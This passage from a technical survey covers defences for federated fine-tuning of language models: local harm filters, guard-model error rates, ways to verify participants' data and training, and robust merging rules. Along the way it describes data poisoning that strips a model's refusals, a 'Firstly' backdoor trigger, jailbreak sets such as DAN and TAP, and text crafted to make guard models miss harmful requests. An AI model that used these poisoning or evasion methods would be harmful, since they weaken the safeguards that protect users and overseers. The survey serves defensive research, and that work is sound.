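3. The software builds a new preference pair, with a stock refusal as the preferred answer and the threatening letter as the rejected one.
4. The participant trains on this pair by DPO, together with its unflagged records.

Without the filter, training would have made the letter more likely. At the first training step, the derivative of the DPO loss with respect to the letter's gain is $-\beta/2$ if the letter is the preferred answer and $+\beta/2$ if it is the rejected one. Replacement therefore reverses the record's initial effect on the letter's likelihood without shrinking it, whereas deleting the record would only remove that effect.

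### What the experiment found

Zhu and colleagues tested the filter on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba that already refuses most openly harmful requests. Ten participants trained rank-8 LoRA adapters, and the coordinator selected two participants in each of 100 rounds. The data consisted of about 16,000 prompts, 40 per cent of them harmful. For the harmful part, the researchers took pairs from hh-rlhf, a public dataset of human preferences, and swapped the labels so that the worse answer counted as better. They also added prompts from Sorry-Bench, a collection of requests that models should refuse.

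All figures in the table are percentages. The first three rows give attack success rates. DAN is a collection of 1,405 jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safety training. TAP is a program that rewrites a harmful request until the model complies.

| Test | Before training | Unscreened data | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, attack success | 10.8 | 30.8 | 14.0 |
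| DAN, attack success | 83.56 | 78.51 | 74.80 |
| TAP, attack success | 67.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 |
| XSTest, unsafe requests answered | 24.0 | 44.0 | 25.0 |
| XSTest, safe requests answered | 92.8 | 97.2 | 94.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.9 | 33.9 | 38.9 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 59.6 | 57.9 | 59.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 60.7 | 53.5 | 55.4 |

Unscreened training nearly tripled the attack success rate on AdvBench, and the filter prevented 84 per cent of that increase. The filter preserved most of the model's existing safety training, but that training was weak against jailbreaks from the start. After filtered training, three quarters of the DAN prompts still succeeded.

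XSTest measures over-refusal with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. After filtered training, the model fully answered 94.4 per cent of them, slightly more than before training, so the increase in refusals did not extend to harmless requests.

The score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, recovered only partly. Training on clean data alone gave 45.8. Unscreened data lowered the score by 11.9 points, and the filter restored 5 of them. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the harmful data contained false or deceptive answers. If so, a filter that checks only requests would miss any false answer to a harmless question, and the swapped labels may have produced many such answers.

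The researchers also ran the experiment on the pre-trained version of the same model, which had no safety training. Its attack success rate on AdvBench was 62.8 per cent at the start, 58.7 per cent after unscreened training and 15.8 per cent after filtered training. The same unscreened data thus weakened the chat model's refusals and kept the pre-trained model from learning to refuse much. Even without a filter, starting from the chat model led to a much lower attack success rate, 30.8 per cent against 58.7 per cent.

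### Discard or replace

When participants discarded flagged records, the chat model's attack success rate was 25.6 per cent, compared with 14.0 per cent when they replaced them. Zhu and colleagues argue that deletion leaves a "knowledge void", because the model is never trained to refuse the deleted requests. But some of the remaining harm may come from examples that the filter missed, and the paper gives no error rate for the filter.

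Noh and Baek (2025), in *Responsible Federated LLMs via Safety Filtering and Constitutional AI*, report error rates for a filter that discards the examples it flags. Each of their 20 participants held 1,000 examples from SQuARe, a collection of sensitive questions with acceptable and unacceptable answers, and about 300 of those examples were harmful. The participants used a fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 to check each request together with its answer. The filter caught 73.7 per cent of the harmful examples, and 56.7 per cent of what it flagged was harmful. At those rates, a typical participant would remove about 221 harmful examples and 169 acceptable ones. About 79 harmful examples would remain among 610, so the harmful share would fall from 30 to 13 per cent.

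The safety score on AdvBench, measured by string matching, was 99.6 per cent before training. It fell to 72.5 per cent after unfiltered training and to 81.2 per cent with the filter. When the coordinator retrained the merged model each round on its own corrected answers, the score was 96.2 per cent without the filter. Adding the local filter to this retraining raised the AdvBench score only to 96.3 per cent, but it raised the score on a second safety test, HHH, by 6.4 points.

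Replacing flagged records may work mainly because it adds refusals to the training data. If the filter in FedDetox caught most of the harmful data, the replacement step created thousands of refusals, far more than the 15 or so safety examples per participant that were enough for Al Mamun and colleagues. Participants could instead discard flagged records, and the coordinator could send them all the same small set of well-written refusals. This combination would carry less risk when the filter is wrong, but neither paper tests it.

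The risk arises because replacement trains the model against the original answer, whatever it was. Suppose a record pairs a harmful request with a careful refusal that explains the danger and suggests where to find help. The filter flags the request, and the model is then trained to prefer a stock phrase over the careful refusal.

### Whose definition of harm

A distilled filter also inherits its teacher model's definition of harm. Llama Guard 3 follows a list of hazards from MLCommons, an industry consortium. When Noh and Baek ran it on their data without fine-tuning, it caught 0.5 per cent of the harmful examples, many of which were controversial or biased statements. Its overall accuracy of 70.1 per cent is misleading because 70 per cent of the data was acceptable.

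*Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guard models against rules drawn from more than 150 official policies, using test cases written by language models. Llama Guard 3-8B flagged 69.8 per cent of violations in cybersecurity, but only 19.0 per cent in education and 7.5 per cent in code generation. In law it caught about half, but also flagged many safe texts. IBM's Granite Guardian 3B, a smaller model, caught 84.4 per cent in education and 54.6 per cent in code generation. A bigger model is not necessarily better, so a coordinator should choose the teacher by testing candidates on the participants' fields.

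Kang and colleagues acknowledge that most of their policies come from Western institutions and global platforms. The Kenyan hospital that Jiang and colleagues hope to include would therefore have to screen its data against policies written by others before it could contribute its own judgements.

### Legitimate data that looks harmful

Some professions handle harmful material every day. Security analysts write about malware, and content moderators keep examples of hate speech to help them recognise more of it. Zhu and colleagues mention a developer debugging vulnerable code as a natural source of unsafe data, although most people would want a model to help with that.

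The best measurements of guard models' errors come from medicine. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested guard models on 1,100 harmful medical requests and 1,000 harmless questions from a medical examination dataset. Llama-Guard-3-1B, a smaller relative of the teacher in FedDetox, blocked 98.6 per cent of the harmful requests and 7.4 per cent of the harmless questions. One of the harmless questions it blocked was about drugs that relieve respiratory distress in dying patients. OpenAI's moderation model blocked only 0.2 per cent of the harmless questions but let through 54 per cent of the harmful requests.

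Suppose a hospice holds that question with a correct answer, and the filter flags it. Discarding the record loses one useful example, but replacing the answer with a refusal teaches the model to refuse the question and avoid the correct answer. This has the same effect as an attacker planting a refusal. At an error rate of 7.4 per cent, replacement would turn 37 of a clinic's 500 harmless records into refusals, probably concentrated on a few subjects such as overdoses and end-of-life care. The good XSTest result is weak evidence against this risk because the harmless data in that experiment was general instructions rather than clinical records.

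Flags are also less reliable when a smaller share of the data is harmful. If 400 of 1,000 records are harmful, a filter with Llama-Guard-3-1B's error rates flags about 394 of them and 44 harmless ones, so nine flags in ten are right. If only 10 are harmful, it flags nearly all 10 and about 73 harmless ones, so only about one flag in eight is right. An experiment with 40 per cent harmful data therefore makes replacing flagged records look more useful than it would be where harmful data is rarer, and a hospital with clean records could lose more from the filter than it gains.

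Raising the threshold should reduce false flags but miss more harm, though the effect may be small. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, found that most of Llama Guard 3's predictions on one set of requests had a confidence between 90 and 100 per cent. When most scores lie this close to 0 or 1, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 changes few decisions. Across seven sets, the model's confidence also differed from its accuracy by an average of 16.1 percentage points, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that nine in ten such requests are harmful. A student that copies these scores may have the same problems. Zhu and colleagues do not state their threshold, so a coordinator would have to find its own by asking participants in each field to label a sample of their records.

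### Checking quality instead of harm

Other local checks look for poor data rather than dangerous data. *Enhancing Data Quality in Federated Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2024) proposes a common quality standard based on a small set of reference examples, which gives considerable power to whoever selects them. Du, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *FedDQC*, instead have participants score each record by how much the request helps the current model predict the answer:

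$$s(q,a)=L(a)-L(a\mid q)$$

$L(a)$ is the model's loss on the answer alone, and $L(a\mid q)$ is its loss when the request comes first. An answer that belongs to a different request scores low because the request it is paired with does little to make it more predictable. Participants drop records that score below a common threshold and train on the rest from highest score to lowest, rescoring as the model improves.

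Du and colleagues deliberately made half the data low-quality. Accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, rose from 0.681 without the check to 0.751 with it, about the same as standard training on clean data (0.750). Scoring took about 1 per cent of the training time, so the check is fast enough to run alongside a safety filter.

A score for how closely a response fits its request could not replace a safety filter. A fluent answer to a dangerous request would probably score well. A stock refusal might score lower because it fits thousands of requests, so a strict threshold could remove the examples that teach safety. The paper does not test either case.

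### Participants that do not run the filter

All these checks depend on the participant's cooperation. A malicious participant can skip the filter, ignore its results or send a manipulated update. In the attack by Ye and colleagues, a local filter would have screened only the seven honest participants' data.

Sending the filter to everyone also gives attackers a copy to test their examples on. Guard models are often easy to mislead. Kang and colleagues took harmful requests that five leading guard models had all flagged and added text meant to mislead the models. On average, the most robust model then missed 19.8 per cent of the requests and the weakest missed 92.8 per cent. No comparable test of the small classifier in FedDetox has been published.

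Participants also have to trust the coordinator. A coordinator that wanted the model to avoid some subject could send out a filter that flags that subject, and honest participants would then produce the planted refusals themselves. Participants can guard against this by reading the flagged records before training, which only they can do.

The coordinator receives an ordinary update whether or not the participant runs the filter, so a coordinator that wants to rely on local screening needs proof that the participant ran the agreed filter on the data it then used for training. Tao and colleagues instead inspect the updates, which does not require the participant's cooperation.

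## Who can verify the local data, and what each check proves

Suppose a hospital joins a federation. It reports that it ran the coordinator's filter, trained for ten steps on 500 preference pairs and sent back the resulting update. The hospital is making four separate claims:

- Execution: the agreed filter and training program ran, without changes.
- Use: they ran on these 500 pairs and on nothing else.
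- Origin: the hospital's own doctors rated the answers.
- Judgement: the ratings are medically sound, and the doctors meant them.

Each claim can be true while the next is false. The hospital could run the right program on data other than the 500 pairs, or on pairs it bought from a broker. It could also use genuine ratings from tired doctors who always picked the first answer.

Most research on verifiable training deals with execution and use, but the attacks described earlier often interfered with neither. The hostile participants in the experiments by Ye and colleagues followed the training procedure exactly, so a proof that they had done so would have been valid even though the examples they trained on were harmful.

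### The participant's own word

The participant is the only party that can read every record, compare it with the source files and ask the people who wrote it. This is the most useful check for a careless participant, and it requires only staff time, but the coordinator has to take the result on trust.

The coordinator cannot check an update by repeating the training and comparing the results, because the participant will not share its data. The coordinator has everything else it needs, since it sent out the starting weights and can prescribe the settings. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for enforcing rules on very large training runs, describes a harder case, in which a developer would probably refuse to reveal its data, weights and settings to a verifier.

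### Protected hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a computer that hides a program and its memory from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement about the program it is running. To check a participant this way, the parties would proceed as follows:

1. The coordinator publishes the training program and its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
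2. The participant loads the program into its TEE.
3. The processor computes the hash of the loaded program and signs it with a key that the chip maker has certified.
4. The coordinator checks the signature and compares the hashes.

Matching hashes show that the expected code ran, as long as the hardware is sound. To show which data the code used, the program also has to hash the data it reads and include that hash in the signed statement. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) argues that TEEs alone cannot settle disputes about which data a developer used. That is true if the signed statement covers only the code, but a statement that also includes a hash of the input does identify the data, though not where it came from.

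Two published systems for federated computation use attestation to let devices check the server, rather than the reverse. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google design in which a device verifies the server's program before its data is released for processing. Each upload lists every computation that may ever use it, and a service inside a TEE holds the decryption keys. In *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024), the operator publishes the program for inspection, and each device checks the attestation before sending anything. These systems reduce the "trust of the server" that McMahan and colleagues still needed in 2016, but they give the server no evidence about the devices' data.

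The Google design could still help a coordinator. Eichner and colleagues suggest that a TEE on the server could train models too large to send to devices, using data the devices upload in encrypted form. The coordinator's filter could run in the same TEE, where a participant could neither skip it nor alter the update afterwards. However, the records would have to leave their owner's premises, which many participants want to avoid.

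Protected hardware now slows computing fairly little. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that protection on Nvidia's B200 chips reduced the throughput of language models by about 1 to 3 per cent with well-configured software, and by 30 to 40 per cent with standard settings. Both work for a vendor, Confidential.ai. An independent paper, *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), reports that matrix multiplication on the related B300 runs at 99.8 per cent of its normal speed. Serving a model still loses about 26 per cent on that chip and 10 per cent on a slower one, because protection slows data transfer between the processor and the GPU.

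These figures are for answering requests, not training. Asad and Grunseid, who also measured training, attribute the overhead to a fixed delay for each operation that the host starts and to encrypted traffic between GPUs. A participant that trains a small adapter on one GPU has no traffic between GPUs, so its overhead may well be modest. Many participants will find it harder to obtain a suitable machine than to tolerate the overhead.

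Attestation also requires trusting the chip maker and anyone with physical access to the machine. Eichner and colleagues excluded physical attacks from their threat model because they thought such attacks required great sophistication. But Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes a cheap, simple attack that defeats the latest protections from all three major chip makers, provided the attacker has physical access and controls the operating system.

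A participant that trains on its own machine has physical access to it, so attestation from that machine is good evidence that a careless participant ran the right program, but weaker evidence about a malicious one. Renting the machine from an independent data centre would remove that access, but the participant would have to send its data there.

### Committing to the data and opening a sample

A participant can also commit to its data before anyone checks it. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposes doing this with a hash tree. For example, a participant with 500 records hashes each one together with a random number, so that others cannot guess a record and test the guess against its hash. It then hashes the results in pairs and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains after nine levels. The participant signs the root and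 sends it to the coordinator.

If the participant later changes any record, the root no longer matches. To open one record, the participant reveals the record, its random number and nine other hashes from the tree. An auditor can recompute the root from these without seeing the other 499 records.

The order matters. The auditor must choose which records to open after the participant has committed, or the participant could prepare a clean sample. If a share $q$ of the records is bad and the auditor opens $m$ of them at random, the chance of seeing at least one bad record is approximately

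$$P=1-(1-q)^m$$

With 20 openings, the chance of opening at least one bad record is 64 per cent if 5 per cent of the records are bad, and 18 per cent if 1 per cent are. These figures assume independent draws. Drawing 20 different records out of 500 raises the chances only slightly, to about 65 and 18.5 per cent.

For a 95 per cent chance of seeing a bad record, the auditor would have to open 56 of the 500 records in the first case and 225 in the second. In the second case, the participant would have to reveal almost half of its data to check for five bad records.

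How useful this is depends on the attack. The hostile participants in the experiments by Ye and colleagues held only unaligned data, so a single opened record would have exposed them if they had committed to the data they used. The hidden trigger studied by Zhao and colleagues is harder to find, because it needed only 2 per cent of each participant's data to be poisoned. Opening 20 of one participant's records would find a poisoned one about a third of the time. Opening 20 at each of ten participants would find at least one 98 per cent of the time, so auditing the whole federation can catch an attack spread thinly across it. But the auditor also has to recognise the poisoned record, and a factual question that starts with "Firstly" and has a wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake.

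A commitment on its own doesn't show which data the participant trained on. A malicious participant can commit to 500 clean records, open any 20 that the auditor asks for, and train on something else.

### Proving the training

A zero-knowledge proof can close this gap by letting a verifier confirm that a computation on committed data gave a certain result, without revealing the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews the current systems and measures where their overhead arises.

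Most of the work in training consists of matrix multiplications, and every entry of a matrix product is a sum. Many provers handle such sums with the sumcheck protocol. The prover claims that

$$S=\sum_{b\in\{0,1\}^n} f(b_1,\dots,b_n)$$

where $f$ is a polynomial over a finite field, such as the integers modulo a large prime. The two parties then go through $n$ rounds:

1. The prover sends a polynomial in one variable. It is supposed to equal the sum with that variable left open.
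2. The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the number claimed so far.
3. The verifier picks a random number for the variable, and the polynomial's value there becomes the claim for the next round.

After the last round, the verifier needs to check only one value of $f$. A sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points, so a cheating prover's false polynomial passes a check at a random point with probability at most $d$ divided by the size of the field. This probability is negligible for fields of around $2^{254}$ elements. Functions such as softmax don't reduce to simple sums, so the prover instead shows that each input and output pair appears in an agreed table.

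Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built such proofs for LoRA fine-tuning in *zkLoRA*. On one A100 GPU, proving a single training step on a single example took 122 seconds for a 3-billion-parameter model and 249 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter one. Computing the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Verification took less than four seconds. Xia and colleagues, one of whom also worked on zkLoRA, estimate that the proof takes about a thousand times as long as the training step. Proving is slow because the prover has to replace fast, low-precision arithmetic with arithmetic in a finite field and account for every intermediate value.

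In the main experiment by Ye and colleagues, three participants each trained for ten steps in each of 100 rounds, for a total of 3,000 steps. At the speeds reported by Liao and colleagues, proving every step would take 10 to 28 days of GPU time and lengthen each round by 45 to 135 minutes. A small project with valuable data might accept that. But these figures are for one example per step, and larger batches would take longer. Reusing the commitments to the frozen base model, as Xia and colleagues recommend, should save some of the work.

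Akgül and colleagues report shorter times of 17 to 31 seconds per step, and a final check that takes less than a fifth of a second for the whole run. But Xia and colleagues list the size of Akgül and colleagues' model as not reported, so it is hard to say whether the method is faster. The proofs also require fixed-point arithmetic, which raised perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) by 2 to 3 per cent. The scheme commits the participant to a manifest that lists sources, licences and limits on how often it may use each source.

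A valid proof of training shows that a participant ran the training program and used the committed data in it. Relying on the proof requires trusting the cryptography and the correct translation of the training program into equations, but not a chip maker. Its main limitation is that it doesn't show whether the data is safe, so a participant can commit to 500 harmful examples and correctly prove that they trained on them.

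### Proving a property of the data or the model

A verifier can also ask for proofs that are more useful than a proof of training. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes one such system, ZkAudit. The developer first commits to its data and weights and proves that the weights resulted from training on that data. Auditors can then ask for the value of any function they choose, with a proof that the developer computed it correctly.

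In a federation, that function could be the coordinator's safety filter. The participant would prove how many of its 500 records the filter flagged without revealing any of them. Nobody appears to have tried this, but a rough estimate suggests it is feasible. Xia and colleagues list a system that proves one pass of a short input through GPT-2 in 21.8 seconds. At that rate, 500 records would take about three hours, and the filter by Zhu and colleagues has a fifth as many parameters as GPT-2. Longer records would take more time, and the count would include all of the filter's errors.

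*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how the finished model performs, without proving anything about how it was trained. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test sequences, so the trainer cannot adjust the model to the test. The trainer then proves the committed model's score on those sequences. If the auditor uses examples of refusals, the score measures how much probability the model assigns to those refusals, but it doesn't show what the model would write when generating its own answer.

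For a sequence of 512 tokens, proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds with models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds with a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving the results of a test with 500 such sequences on the larger model would take about 18 hours, plus the time for the operations that Liang and colleagues did not measure. A coordinator has little use for such a proof, since it holds the merged model and can test it directly. Participants or a regulator could use the proof if the coordinator wanted to keep the weights secret. The proof would not show which data produced the model.

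*ZKPROV* (2025) cryptographically ties a model's answers to a dataset that some authority has approved, without proving the whole training process. The quality of this evidence depends largely on how the authority decides what to approve.

### Cheaper evidence from replay

Statistical checks take much less computation than proofs. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any protocol that convinces a verifier which data produced a model. One of the paper's methods has the trainer commit to its random seed in advance. Another can reveal whether a certain record was used in training, because a model briefly fits recent examples better than others.

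Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, object that evidence of training on the declared data doesn't rule out training on other data too. This is a serious weakness for a coordinator, because a participant could train on its 500 declared records and add ten poisoned ones.

A verifier can look for such additions by repeating parts of the training. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a public trust for training data. The developer would save its model at regular intervals so that the trust could repeat selected stretches of training and compare the results. The trust would also have to test whether the first saved model was random, since the developer might have already trained it on private data. A federated coordinator can skip that test because it supplied the starting model.

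In the method by Liu and Sharma, the trainer's software records a hash of the data and a compressed fingerprint of the weights at every step. It then replays randomly chosen steps to check that the declared data leads from one fingerprint to the next. If it replays each step with probability $p$, it catches at least one of $k$ false steps with a probability of about $1-(1-p)^k$. With ten local steps and a 10 per cent replay rate, the probability is 65 per cent for a participant that falsifies all ten steps, but only 10 per cent for one that falsifies a single step. Since a coordinator may call on the same participant many times, one that keeps cheating would probably be caught eventually.

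For a model with 2 billion parameters, training with recording took at most 1.19 times as long as ordinary training and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. A verifier can use the finished record to check whether the trainer used a particular example. With full access to the training data, the verifier can also confirm that the trainer left a particular example out.

The method's low overhead comes with a stronger assumption. In the practical version, an obfuscated program on the trainer's own machine signs the record, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can neither forge nor extract it. They designed the method for reproducibility in machine-learning research, where most trainers have a reputation to lose. A malicious participant in an open federation may have more reason to attack the program and less to fear from being caught.

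### Where the data came from

All of these methods start checking when the data enters the program, so only someone who was present earlier can confirm where it came from. *Laminator* (2024), a framework for attested statements about models, therefore relies on the chip maker to vouch for the hardware that attests the computation, and on separate trusted certifiers to vouch for facts that no computation can establish, including the data's origin.

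The software that the hospital's doctors use to rate answers could sign each rating when a doctor enters it. The signature must cover the request, both answers and the choice between them, because a signature on the texts alone would stay valid if someone swapped the labels, as Zhu and colleagues did in their experiment.

Signing takes very little computation, but someone has to issue the keys, protect them and revoke them when staff leave. This is realistic for hospitals that already manage digital identities, but much less so for chat logs from thousands of phones. Anyone relying on the signatures also has to trust the signer, since a hospital that runs its own signing system can sign any data. Even an honest signature shows only that a particular doctor entered a rating, and that doctor may have been careless or wrong.

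### People who read the data

An outside auditor with access to the premises can read records, compare them with the originals and interview the people who made them. This is the only outside check that bears on all four claims. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* suggests third-party verifiers with a legal duty of secrecy, which would suit participants whose data must stay on site.

Auditing takes a lot of expert time. At five minutes per record, checking 20 records from each of ten participants would take about 17 hours, and checking 225 from each would take nearly 190. The auditor also needs a commitment to the data that the participant made before the visit, and some evidence that the committed data was used in training. Otherwise the participant can present good examples that it never used.

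An auditor can say with some confidence that a rating is unsound if it contradicts current medical guidelines. On contested questions, the audit may measure only how far the participant's values differ from the auditor's, and the auditor cannot tell by reading a rating whether it was sincere.

The coordinator can run a test that takes less work if it supplies the requests that participants rate. It plants pairs for which it already knows the right choice among the other items and counts each participant's mistakes on them. The formula for spot checks also applies here, with the participant's error rate as $q$. Honest raters also make mistakes, so a single one is weak evidence of dishonesty.

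A hostile participant can pass a test of planted items by answering correctly whenever the right choice is obvious and favouring its own interests elsewhere. Planted items are therefore better for finding careless raters than dishonest ones. They don't cover data that participants collect themselves, and everyone has to trust the coordinator's answer key.

### What open training networks check

Open networks that train models on strangers' computers have had to solve part of this problem in practice. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with the help of machines that anyone could contribute. These machines only generated answers to set tasks. Trusted validators checked the answers before they reached the trusted cluster that did the training.

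The validators checked three things:

- Whether the machine used the right model. Each answer came with a compact record of the model's internal states. A validator can recompute these from the finished text up to 100 times faster than the machine can generate it.
- Whether the machine cut corners. An answer had to reach the length limit or end at a point where the model gave stopping a probability above 10 per cent, so that contributors couldn't save effort by breaking off early.
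- Whether it worked on its assigned tasks. A formula based on the machine's address and the training step determined these, which kept contributors from picking easy ones.

If a file failed, the network penalised the contributor and expelled its machine. The records slowed generation by only about 1 per cent, and the validators usually finished within a minute because they tested a random sample.

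These checks test computation. The training data consisted of 285,000 tasks in mathematics and programming, and software scored each answer by comparing it with a known solution or running tests on the code. No contributor supplied private data or opinions, so there was little need to check where data came from or whether someone's judgement was sound. For alignment data, there is no equivalent test of whether a model should have refused a borderline request.

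Assigning tasks could still be useful in a federation. If a formula decides which requests a participant rates, a hostile participant cannot concentrate on the topic it wants to influence.

Xia and colleagues mention another approach, in which several providers repeat the same computation and a referee settles any differences. It works if at least one provider is honest. However, each provider needs the same input, so the approach is unsuitable for private records.

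### The checks compared

| Check | Execution | Use | Origin | Judgement | Whom one must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's own statement | Its word | Its word | Its word | Its word | The participant |
| Protected hardware | Yes | Yes, if the statement covers the data | No | No | The chip maker and whoever has access to the machine |
| Commitment with spot checks | No | No | No | In the opened records | Whoever reads them |
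| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Yes | Yes | No | No | The cryptography and the translated program |
| Fingerprints and replay | Probably | Probably | No | No | The recording software |
| Signed provenance | No | No | Yes | No | The signer |
| Auditor on site | In part | In part | In part | In a sample | The auditor |
| Planted test items | No | No | No | On those items | The coordinator's answer key |

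The methods that work at scale check execution and use, but checking judgement requires people to review samples. A small consortium could sensibly combine a commitment before training, protected hardware in an independent data centre, and an auditor who opens a sample of the committed records. An open project with thousands of anonymous participants could hardly afford the auditor.

### Who has to check

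The European Union's AI Act puts most duties on the provider, the party that develops a system or model and places it on the market under its own name. In a federation, the provider will often be the coordinator. Jiang and colleagues point out that certain uses of language models count as high-risk under the Act and carry extra data requirements. Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 10 will require training data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Providers will also have to address where the data came from and how people labelled it.

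A coordinator that has never seen the data cannot meet these requirements from its own knowledge. The Act's recitals mention technology that protects privacy by bringing algorithms to the data, but they leave the data governance requirements in place. They also allow providers to rely on third parties that certify data governance and dataset integrity. An outside auditor is therefore the most obvious route to compliance, with commitments and attestation as supporting evidence.

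Companies that only adapt a general-purpose model face lighter rules. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies such a model generally becomes a provider of it when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning with LoRA adapters uses a tiny fraction of that. A federation could therefore change what a widely used model refuses without taking on a general-purpose provider's duties, unless its product counts as high-risk.

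Some distributed schemes have no coordinator, so participants exchange models directly with their neighbours and average them. Jiang and colleagues consider the objection that nobody in such a network can exclude a malicious participant, keep an audit trail or answer for the result. They accept that the AI Act requires an identifiable deployer and that a network of anonymous participants may not have one.

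They reply that participants need not be anonymous, because recognised institutions can work together under data-sharing agreements. They add that zero-knowledge proofs and logs that nobody can rewrite can help reconstruct where contributions came from, and that a small group of auditing participants could provide accountability while keeping most of the benefits of a decentralised network.

The first two replies help to establish who did what, but neither settles who is accountable for a merged model that harms someone. The third does, by giving a few members much of a coordinator's role. Jiang and colleagues seem to recognise this, calling full decentralisation the ideal but "accountable near-decentralized systems" the practical target. Whoever takes on that role will need the participants' cooperation for almost every check in the table.

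## Inspecting and weighting the updates

After each round of local training, the coordinator can examine the updates on its own. Each update is a list of numbers, 3.41 million for the adapters in the experiments by Tao and colleagues. The coordinator can measure an update's length and direction, compare it with other updates, or add it to the shared model and test the result. It can then leave the update out of the merge or give it less weight.

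### Alternatives to the mean

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that averaging gives no protection against a participant that can send any update. If that participant knows the other updates, it can set the weighted mean to any value. Robust aggregation rules are meant to limit how far a few extreme updates can move the result.

Two such rules treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of those participants sent for that parameter. The trimmed mean drops the same share of values from each end and averages the rest. With ten participants and a share of 20 per cent, it drops the two highest and two lowest values and averages the other six.

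Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how much accuracy these rules can preserve. Suppose $m$ participants hold $n$ examples each and a share $\alpha$ of the participants is hostile. For a well-behaved class of loss functions, the error of the trimmed mean is of the order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\left(\alpha+\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\right)$$

and no rule can do better, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The term $\alpha$ is the cost of the attackers, and $1/\sqrt{m}$ is ordinary sampling error. With three hostile participants out of ten, the two terms are almost equal, at 0.30 and 0.32.

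This result assumes that all honest participants draw their examples from the same distribution, but participants in a federation usually have different data. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), the error of both rules can also grow with the square root of the number of parameters under weaker assumptions about the data. For 3.41 million parameters, the square root is about 1,850.

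Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. The coordinator first estimates the number of attackers $f$ among the $n$ updates. It then gives each update $V_i$ the score

$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N(i)}\lVert V_i-V_j\rVert^2$$

where $N(i)$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $V_i$. Krum keeps the update with the lowest score and discards all the others. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several low-scoring updates.

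Krum's guarantee requires that $2f+2<n$, where $f$ of the $n$ updates come from attackers, that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution, and that they vary little compared with the length of the true gradient. Tolerating three attackers therefore takes at least nine updates in a round. Ye and colleagues merged only three per round, so the guarantee would not cover even one attacker. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) adapts Multi-Krum to tolerate any number of attackers below half, which would allow at most one among three updates.

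*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) introduces FoolsGold, a defence against an attacker that joins under several names. In the paper's demonstration of the attack, ten honest participants each held images of one handwritten digit, and two fake participants held images of the digit 1 labelled as 7. The merged model misread 96.2 per cent of the 1s as 7s. With one fake participant, it misread 35.9 per cent.

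FoolsGold measures the angles between participants' updates, including those from earlier rounds, and gives less weight to participants whose updates are too alike. It needs no estimate of the number of attackers. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) describes its "pardoning" step, which is meant to reduce false alarms. The paper also notes that FoolsGold rescales its scores so that the highest equals 1, because it assumes that at least one participant is honest.

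Krum favours updates that lie close together, while FoolsGold treats close similarity as a sign of collusion. A coordinator that cannot see the data has little basis for choosing between these opposite assumptions.

### Results against attacks on refusals

Ye and colleagues tested these four rules and two others against their attack. DnC uses a matrix decomposition to find and remove a preset number of suspected attackers, and Residual recalculates the participants' weights. The table gives MD-Judge safety scores in per cent. Three of the ten participants are hostile in every row except the first.

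| Merging rule | LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | LMSYS-Chat, MaliciousGen | WildChat, BeaverTails | WildChat, MaliciousGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no attack | 66.15 | 66.15 | 43.27 | 43.27 |
| FedAvg | 25.96 | 11.35 | 12.31 | 5.78 |
| Median | 23.85 | 13.65 | 10.58 | 10.19 |
| Trimmed mean | 26.35 | 9.62 | 14.04 | 5.96 |
| Krum | 27.88 | 16.73 | 9.42 | 7.89 |
| DnC | 25.38 | 12.12 | 7.12 | 9.04 |
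| FoolsGold | 25.00 | 12.12 | 10.96 | 6.35 |
| Residual | 23.65 | 10.19 | 10.77 | 6.15 |

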